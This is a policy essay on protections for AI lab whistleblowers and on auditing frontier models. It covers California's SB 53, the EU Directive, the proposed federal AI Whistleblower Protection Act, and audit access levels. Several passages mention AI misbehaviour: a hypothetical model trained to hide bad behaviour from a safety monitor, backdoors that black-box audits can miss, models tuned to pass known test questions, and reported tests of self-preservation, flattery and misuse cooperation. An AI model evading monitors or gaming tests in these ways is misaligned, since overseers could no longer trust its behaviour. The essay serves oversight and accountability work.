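Assume that if managers believe her, they fix the problem and leave her alone. If they don't, there is some chance that they retaliate and she loses all her equity. She may then recover part of it through the courts. Her expected loss is:

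$2 million × chance of not being believed × chance of retaliation × share she fails to recover

At the start, she has a 50% chance of being believed and a 50% chance of retaliation if she isn't, and she can expect to recover 25% of what she loses. Her expected loss is $2 million × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = $375,000.

She also cares about the danger itself. Reporting has only a 50% chance of getting it fixed, so a fix would have to be worth at least $750,000 to her for reporting to make sense ($375,000 ÷ 0.5). The table shows how both figures change if one of the three percentages improves by 25 points. The last column drops the assumption that being believed protects her, so managers retaliate just as often when they know she is right.

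| Change | Expected loss | What a fix must be worth to her | The same, if being believed does not protect her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $375,000 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Chance of retaliation falls from 50% to 25% | $187,500 | $375,000 | $750,000 |
| Chance of being believed rises from 50% to 75% | $187,500 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Share recovered rises from 25% to 50% | $250,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

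If being believed protects an engineer who reports a problem, it matters most, because it makes retaliation less likely and the report more likely to succeed. Otherwise, reducing retaliation matters most. Whether being believed protects her depends on the kind of harm. Managers who didn't know about a monitoring gap have good reason to thank the engineer once a test proves her right, but managers who hid a bad test result have more to fear from an employee with good evidence. A quick test would therefore help the engineer but do little for staff who expose concealment, who need protection from the people they expose.

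Better legal remedies help least in the first case, and delay weakens them further. Wilson and colleagues describe John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. The official investigation of his retaliation claim took nearly four years, and another three passed before he gave his deposition. He died by suicide before finishing it. If the employee values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, a payment after seven years is worth about half its face value to her. Raising the share she recovers from 25% to 50% would then roughly offset the delay.

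The calculation exaggerates the loss, because an employer that fires someone can normally cancel only her unvested shares. If half of her equity had vested and was safe, every figure in the table would halve, but the order would stay the same. The calculation also understates how bad the gamble feels, because for someone in Kokotajlo's position, a one-in-four chance of losing nearly everything is worse than a certain loss of a quarter.

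### Work, reputation and proof

An employee who speaks out can lose things that a court cannot easily restore. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who loses her job at one has few other places to do the same work, and those companies may hesitate to hire someone known for reporting her employer. They sometimes hire each other's critics, as Markov's move to Anthropic shows, but someone who has criticised the whole industry is less able to count on this. An employee on a work visa may also have little time to find a new sponsor.

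Retaliation can also be too slight to challenge. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager can leave someone off an interesting project or give her a lukewarm review, and each decision will have a plausible explanation. Another employee had not known of any government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. These accounts come from an anonymous survey whose full results had not been published at the time, so they illustrate such fears but can't establish how common the fears are.

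Reporting a concern is riskier for employees who are isolated from others with the same concern. After the death of a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, ten more employees went public with concerns. Wilson and colleagues argue that the company could dismiss whistleblowers one at a time because they did not know about each other. Secret exit agreements may have had a similar effect at OpenAI by making it hard for departing employees to learn that colleagues shared their worries.

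It can be hard to prove why someone was fired. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

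The timing fits retaliation, but it also fits a colleague's complaint that happened to come during the dispute over the launch. To tell which, an investigator would want to know when the complaint arrived, whether the people who judged it knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives facing similar accusations. The company holds nearly all of that evidence, and the public record is too thin to show which account is right.

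Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower law, argue that the difficulty of proving retaliation also deters the staff who remain. They have a point even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who saw a colleague lose her job after objecting to a launch might keep quiet, and the company could do little to reassure that employee without publishing the colleague's confidential personnel file. An outside investigator whom both sides trusted could help. Who has to prove what also matters a great deal, and this differs between laws.

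### What an internal channel has to settle

A good internal channel would reduce many of these risks, because people don't have to go public about a problem that the lab fixes quickly. Its rules need to specify who may use it, who receives reports, whether reports can be anonymous, who investigates them, and where the person reporting can appeal.

In June 2024, OpenAI said that its staff could raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous "integrity hotline". That month, several current employees endorsed the "right to warn" letter anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation, so some staff evidently didn't trust these channels. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders look for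 gaps and lets employees read the rules without having to ask for them, which might attract attention.

OpenAI has also said it does not prohibit staff from disclosing information to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues doubt that this is a promise not to punish staff who do so, and they note that it does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress. An employee who relied on the statement could still be reassigned for making a disclosure.

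Who receives a report matters as much as the right to send it. If an engineer's complaint about a launch goes to the executive who set the launch date, anonymity will not get it a fair hearing. One safeguard is a senior officer whose main job is risk. Of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic's described such a post in detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft and two smaller developers scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the rest scored zero. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was still part of management, so a complaint about the officer's own decisions would have had to go elsewhere, such as to the board.

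Anonymity also protects lab staff less than it seems to. The engineer's report would mention a nine-day gap in one monitor's records, and perhaps four people had looked at those records, so her manager could guess who wrote it. If she left out the details to protect herself, nobody could check the claim. A reporting channel can reduce this problem by passing the details to an investigator outside her part of the company, who tells her managers only what they need to fix the fault.

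### Does a written policy mean a working channel?

Two studies of other industries suggest that it often does, but with many exceptions. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained more than a million internal reports from a company that runs hotlines for US public companies. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in reporting (roughly the gap between an average company and one whose staff report fairly often) was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the following three years.

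The study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. It is still good evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company. A lab whose hotline receives almost no reports may have few problems, or its staff may not trust the hotline.

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of about 250 companies by contacting them with inquiries about possible misconduct, much as a worried employee might. About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle that would have hindered a report. Reading the companies' policies would not have revealed which ones, because all of them had a hotline on paper.

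AI labs differ from these companies because a hotline operator who can recognise expenses fraud may not understand a report about how a model is monitored. A lab's board could test for this problem with Soltes's method, by having someone submit a realistic technical concern without warning the people who run the channel. The board could then measure how long the concern takes to reach someone who understands it and has the authority to delay a release.

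## Which disclosures the law protects

An employee who does not trust her company's hotline can take her concern to the government, but the law shields her from retaliation only if her report is a protected disclosure. Whether it qualifies depends on who makes it, what it concerns, who receives it and whether she has good enough grounds for believing it. If it fails any of these tests, the company may be free to fire her for making it. Even if it qualifies, her protection depends on who has to prove what in court and on what she can recover.

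### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, includes whistleblower protections written for AI labs. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers that January, and only OpenAI as a large one. The list has probably grown since, because labs keep using more computing power.

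SB 53's strongest protections apply to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). LawAI points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The engineer who found the monitoring gap maintains data systems, so she could not be sure that the definition covered her.

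A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
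- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a human directs therefore falls outside the definition, no matter how many people it hurts. LawAI adds that hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways. The engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, but she would still have to connect nine days of missing alerts to a disaster of this size.

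An employee might do better to report a violation of law. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. If the lab's framework promised to monitor every tool the model uses and the lab left one unmonitored, she could report that as a violation without estimating how many people the gap might kill.

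The wording of a lab's framework therefore matters to its staff. A lab that promises only to "consider" a step can skip it without breaking the law, so its employees have less to report. They would also have less to report if Congress overrode the state's transparency rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one version of the FRONTIER Act would do so.

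Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. It also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, so an employee could make a protected report about a legal but dangerous activity and get no response.

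### Proof, remedies and the anonymous channel in California

The burden of proof matters because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives, as in OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

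Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired her regardless. The company would win under the usual standard, which requires only that its account is more likely than not to be true. It would lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence. Courts do not fix a number for that standard, but it is well above 60%. The rule would probably not have helped the OpenAI executive if she had raised only child-safety concerns, which would be unlikely to meet the catastrophic threshold. She would have had a better claim if she had reported a violation of the law, because California applies the same two steps to those reports.

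A court can also issue a temporary order, for instance to keep the employee in her job, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other staff. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. For someone facing years of litigation, such an order may be worth more than compensation at the end.

It is less clear how much money she could recover. Two whistleblower lawyers object in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that SB 53 does not expressly let her claim for economic harm or emotional distress. LawAI thinks she could sue for damages under California's existing employment law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts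 as a large developer.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally and send the person who reports monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a complaint. The process would not help the engineer much, since her launch is a week away and the next quarterly summary may come after it.

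LawAI finds other weaknesses in the channel. The company's own lawyers may run it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to find out who made a report. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can claim retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore follow the procedure and have no remedy under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports to the state, which should show whether employees use that route.

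### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers employees, the self-employed, contractors' and suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation through their own work, which matters when both members of a couple work in AI.

The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, and Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that Act. Under the Act's timetable, Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Before Article 87 applied, the Directive protected people who used the tool only if their report also concerned rules it already covered, such as those on product safety or privacy. The tool accepts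 anonymous reports and lets the office ask the sender questions without learning their identity.

The Directive protects reports of breaches, not of dangers alone. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". An employee in Paris may therefore be able to report a danger as a breach even if it would be lawful in California. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it.

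Under the Directive, a whistleblower may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Ganz and Koch point to the Directive's deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. Article 15 also protects her if she goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action in time. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the public interest is in imminent danger, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success.

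Under the Directive, an employee has to show in court only that she made the report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must presume that the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it acted on justified grounds. An employee in Europe can therefore start with less evidence than one in California. But the Directive works through national laws, so penalties and compensation differ between countries.

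### General US federal law and UK law

No federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Congress has instead passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, which could include lying to investors about safety. Courts in many states also forbid employers to fire people for reasons that violate "public policy", but employees can rarely predict whether a court will apply that rule to them.

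The UK's Employment Rights Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several wrongs. These include a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. Protection is easiest to get for a report to the employer or a lawyer, somewhat harder for a report to a regulator on an official list, and hardest for a report to the press. An employment tribunal can award compensation with no upper limit.

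### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025, and the House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. The act would protect AI workers throughout the United States under one federal law, whatever the size of their company.

Section 2 of the bill defines two things that people may report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about security at OpenAI dealt with this kind of danger. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of casualties. Section 2 also covers current and former employees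 and independent contractors.

Section 3(a) forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against these people for reporting. The person must reasonably believe the conduct fits one of the definitions. She may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague who she reasonably believes has authority to act.

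Under section 3(b), a whistleblower who suffers retaliation complains to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary has not decided within 180 days, the whistleblower can sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation safety law, which has the same two steps as SB 53. A whistleblower who wins gets their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes their legal costs.

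The bill gives an employee up to six years to start a court case, but she must first complain to the Labor Department, and the aviation law normally allows only 90 days for that. A court could read the two deadlines together in a way that bars an employee who waited four months to see a lawyer.

Under Section 3(c), whistleblowers cannot sign away these rights, even by agreeing to settle disputes in private arbitration. That would have overridden much of OpenAI's old exit agreement. But the bill does not forbid companies from writing such terms. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend copying the SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers, since even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. SB 53 already goes further here by barring frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting.

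Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, also object that it covers only breaches of federal law. Most of the new rules for AI labs come from states. Someone who reported that her lab had broken California's framework rules would therefore have no federal protection unless she could also point to a substantial danger.

The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The tracking site BillTrack50 listed seven sponsors from both parties and no action after the bill's referral to the Senate's health and labour committee on the day it was introduced. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block.

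The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that has held the bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

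### One contractor and three recipients

In a hypothetical case, a lab hires an independent contractor to test its models for weaknesses by attacking them. He discovers that the lab is training a model by rewarding it for passing the safety monitor's checks. He fears that the model is learning to hide bad behaviour from the monitor rather than to behave well. No American law forbids this training method, and the lab's published framework does not mention it. When he raises his concern, his contact at the lab thanks him but makes no changes.

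He first tells a regulator. When he hears nothing back, he tells an outside evaluator, a research group that tests models for several labs. Finally, he tells a journalist. The table shows whether the law would protect him from retaliation each time, assuming he works where the law applies.

| Law | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | No, because he is not an employee | No | No |
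| Existing US federal law | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if he reasonably believes that the lab failed to respond appropriately to a substantial danger | Probably not | No |
| EU Directive and Article 87 | Yes, if he has reasonable grounds to believe that the practice breaches the AI Act | Probably not | Yes, if he also meets the conditions for going public |
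| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if he counts as a "worker" and the regulator is on the official list for this subject | Possibly, under strict conditions | Possibly, under strict conditions |

If he were an employee in California, he would probably be a covered employee because his job involves looking for dangerous behaviour in models. He could then report to the Attorney General if he had reasonable cause to think that the practice could lead to a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. SB 53 would still not protect him if he went to the evaluator or the journalist.

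Of the three recipients, the evaluator would understand the problem best and could test for it, but the contractor has the least legal protection for telling it. In Europe, the contractor might be protected for telling a newspaper but not for quietly consulting the evaluator, because a private research group is neither an authority nor the public. A lab could fix this without a new law by naming an evaluator as an official recipient in its reporting policy. The EU Directive already allows companies to hire an outside body to run their internal reporting channels.

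### Dangers that break no law

The contractor's case shows why many reformers want the law to cover dangers as well as lawbreaking. LawAI's guide to designing legislation describes a hypothetical lab whose tests show that its model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help with making biological weapons. The lab releases the model anyway. A safety tester who tells the government about this deserves protection even if no legislator has yet thought to ban such a release.

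Companies can fairly object that "danger" is vague. Some people at every lab think building more capable AI is dangerous in itself, so a broad law might turn each disagreement over strategy into a protected disclosure. An employer would then hesitate to discipline someone who kept reporting the same rejected argument.

The usual way to exclude vague complaints is to require that the reported danger be both substantial and specific. The law protecting federal employees uses these words, and Gitau and colleagues note that judges have been interpreting them for three decades. Illinois protects employees of any company who believe in good faith that they are reporting such a danger. The contractor's report about one reward in one training run could pass this test, but a general forecast that AI will escape human control probably would not. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties also excludes vague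 complaints, but it leaves out well-documented dangers to smaller numbers of people.

The federal bill requires a "failure to appropriately respond" as well as a danger. Gitau and colleagues call this language unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the whistleblower would have to prove both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that the company could cite any cosmetic measure as its response. They may overstate the burden, since under section 3(a) the whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

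Timing may be a bigger problem, because the company has not had a chance to respond on the day the engineer finds the monitoring gap. If she tells her manager that evening, she is reporting a danger but arguably not a failure to respond, so the bill might not protect the early internal report that companies say they want. Removing the phrase about failing to respond, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would solve this. Congress could instead keep the phrase only for reports to outsiders.

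### Contractors and evaluators

LawAI notes that labs often use contractors to attack their models and run safety evaluations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have protected contractors, but it set the casualty threshold at 100. The legislature lowered the threshold to 50 and left contractors out. A lab can therefore decide how many of its safety testers the law protects by choosing whether to hire them as employees or contractors.

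The federal bill would cover contractors but leave out many outside evaluators. Staff at a research group that tests a lab's model often work under a partnership agreement, and the lab pays neither them nor their employer. These evaluators might see that the lab had published only its favourable results. Gitau and colleagues want to protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

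Precedents for protecting whistleblowers at AI labs come from finance and government contracting. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

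Labs may object that protecting more people creates more possible sources of leaks, and that they would therefore give evaluators less access. That would be a serious drawback. Protecting only confidential reports to authorities would reduce the risk of leaks, but a lab that fears the reports themselves would still have a reason to keep evaluators out.

Evaluators also need a different remedy. A lab would be more likely to punish an evaluator by refusing to let her group test the next model than by getting her fired. Back pay would not help her, and a judge may be reluctant to order a company to open its unreleased systems to someone it distrusts. Fines would be easier to impose. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a company that retaliates be fined up to 1% of its worldwide revenue, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

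### Rewards and lost equity

SB 53, the EU Directive and the federal bill offer no reward for reporting, but the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Dyck and colleagues' healthcare figures suggest that rewards work. AI staff also hold equity that discourages them from speaking up, which strengthens the case for paying them.

The standard objection to paying whistleblowers is that rewards attract weak or malicious claims and tempt people to wait while a violation grows. The SEC partly addresses this by paying nothing for claims that don't lead to a penalty.

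If a lab has broken no law, it pays no penalty, so there is no money to reward the person who reported the danger. Even if a lab has broken SB 53's transparency rules, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, about what a typical Anthropic engineer receives in equity each year, according to pay figures cited by Ganz and Koch. Rewards could encourage people to expose a lab that lies about its test results, but they would do little for the contractor.

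Protecting what the whistleblower already has would help in both situations. Gitau and colleagues write that courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested equity, and they want the bill to include it explicitly. By the same pay figures, an Anthropic engineer gets 43–56% of her pay in cash. Doubling only the cash part of back pay would give her 86–112% of her normal total pay for the time she was out of work. She would roughly break even if the share price did not change, and the company would pay little more than if it had kept her on. Doubling the equity as well would make retaliation expensive for the company.

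### Trade secrets and security

Labs' strongest argument against broad protection is that whistleblowers may reveal things that should stay secret. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company hire a competitor's staff to obtain the competitor's secrets. A public description of a model's dangerous abilities could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce them.

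Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is immune from civil and criminal liability if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 exempts reports from covered employees from California's public records law and requires officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government.

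California law protects a covered employee from retaliation for reporting a danger to the state's Attorney General even if the danger breaks no law, but the federal immunity applies only to reports of suspected violations of law. A company could argue that it may still sue the employee for revealing the technical details. A judge might reject that argument, since SB 53 is plainly meant to encourage such reports, but an employee could not be sure of that from reading the two laws. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

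The security objection is much stronger against disclosures to the press, which no official can keep confidential. Gitau and colleagues would protect these disclosures when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information. They describe a right to go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States, but there is a precedent for federal employees. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal whom the government had fired for telling a reporter about plans to cut protection on long flights.

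Any such right for AI workers should depend on how much they reveal and on whether they tried other channels first. The engineer could tell a newspaper that her lab was about to release a model with a gap in its monitoring, and that managers had refused to run a test that would take an afternoon. She could do this without naming the tool that the monitor misses.

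## What makes an assessment an audit

If the engineer told a newspaper about the monitoring gap and her managers denied it, readers could not tell who was right. An outside auditor with access to the lab's systems could run the afternoon's test and report the result. But people call many kinds of assessments "audits", and some would not examine the monitor at all.

### Audits and other assessments

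A third-party audit combines an outside assessor, stated criteria and access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way. An assessment that lacks one of these elements may still be useful, but for a different purpose.

An evaluation produces a measurement. For example, it might find that a model completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks. An auditor could use that result as evidence, but she would also have to decide whether it supports what the company said about the model.

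In red teaming, people attack a model or its safeguards as a criminal or a hostile state might. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a more skilled attacker might succeed where the red team fails.

A lab's internal auditors work for the company but not for the team they check. They can often see more than an outsider, but the company controls their pay and careers. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing, where employees certified much of the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees reported "undue pressure" from management. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

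Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Such testing is an evaluation if officials only measure the model, and an audit if they also check the developer's claims against criteria. Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private bodies under government supervision, because agencies struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. Some of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would probably get more work if labs adopted the proposal.

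### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's public models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intend. Each company used its own in-house tests, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested for flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. Anthropic used simulated situations and switched off some of the models' external safeguards.

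Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the tested models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The exchange had some features of an audit. Each tester came from outside the company whose models it tested, knew the technology well, and used tests that the developer had not designed. Switching off safeguards may also have revealed behaviour that an ordinary user would not see. OpenAI (2025) called the exchange a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation" and said it supported accountability.

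The joint safety tests by Anthropic and OpenAI were an evaluation rather than an audit, because the companies measured model behaviour and did not check each other's claims. OpenAI said it was "primarily interested in understanding model propensities for harmful action", according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). A model can't pass or fail such a test until someone decides how much of a propensity is acceptable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported Anthropic's stated aim of helping this kind of testing mature.

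To turn the exchange into an audit, the companies could have agreed on a claim to check, such as that GPT-4.1 refuses 99% of requests for instructions for making illegal drugs. OpenAI would then have had to show Anthropic the records behind the claim, which few companies would want to show a competitor. Each company also had a reason to make its rival look bad, but it had a reason to be gentle too, because the rival was about to publish results about that company's models. Readers could not tell which reason had more influence.

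The results also aged quickly. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time they came out, so they did not cover its newest model.

### What auditors can check, and against what criteria

An auditor can check a model, a safeguard, a written claim or the organisation's conduct, and each needs a different kind of criterion:

- For a model, the criterion is a limit on what it can do or how often it misbehaves, in specified tests under specified conditions.
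- For a safeguard, it is the amount of skill and effort that an attacker should need to get past it.
- For a written claim, the claim itself can serve as the criterion if it is specific enough to be false. Brundage and colleagues give "we thought about safety before deploying this system" as an example of a claim too trivial to be worth verifying.
- For conduct, it is a rule that the organisation should have followed, such as a law, an industry standard or its own safety framework.

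Without agreed criteria, an assessor's report is an opinion. Suppose two assessors find that a lab's monitor catches 92% of the harmful actions they plant. One calls the monitor strong and the other inadequate. Neither is wrong, because nobody has said how many actions the monitor should catch. If the lab had promised 95%, both would have to report that it had broken its promise. An expert's opinion can still be useful, but a company that dislikes it can find another expert.

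Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced widely accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. One early standard, AEF-1, covers how assessors should work rather than how safe a model must be. Auditors could use a company's own commitments in the meantime, but a lab that promised little would pass easily. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also judge companies against regulations and industry best practices.

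Even with good criteria, readers can draw the wrong conclusion if the auditor examined the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might correctly find that a lab's main public model is well controlled, while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Or the lab might give the audited model a new tool a week later, as happened in the engineer's case. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies, and they want each conclusion to lapse when the facts it depends on change.

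### Queries, model internals, documents and staff

An auditor's access also limits what she can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, she can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of its workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets her see everything inside the model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add interviews with staff, who can explain how the company makes decisions in practice.

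Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They also cannot study the model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether a harmless answer came from a safe model or from a filter that blocked a dangerous one. And a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying flaw.

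An auditor with white-box access can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer. She can also train the model a little further to check for dangerous abilities that it does not normally show. With access to documents, she could see which tests the company has already run and concentrate on what it has not tested. Studying the model's weights would not reveal the engineer's monitoring gap, because it lies outside the model.

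*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box query access, because outputs are concrete evidence of a particular system's behavior. Auditors can also use the same queries on systems that work very differently inside, and queries create less risk of leaks than deeper access does. These are good reasons to include queries in every audit, but they do not answer the objection to relying on queries alone.

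Labs worry most about leaks of model weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in regular use.

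### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers must still take on trust. The costs below are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the reader must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | The company's statements are true and its practice matches its documents |
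| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial view of model internals; versions without safeguards; samples of logs and training data; decision and incident records; interviews across several teams | The samples are representative and the company is not deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view of all models; continuous monitoring; any process, decision or relevant employee | The monitoring works, nobody has tampered with the hardware supply, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
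| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus logs that reveal tampering, checks on computer chips, and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or found an unknown flaw in the cryptography |

A high assurance level means that readers can be confident in the auditor's conclusion, which may be that the company's safeguards are very poor. A company that advertises an "AAL-3 audit" without giving the conclusion has told its customers very little about safety.

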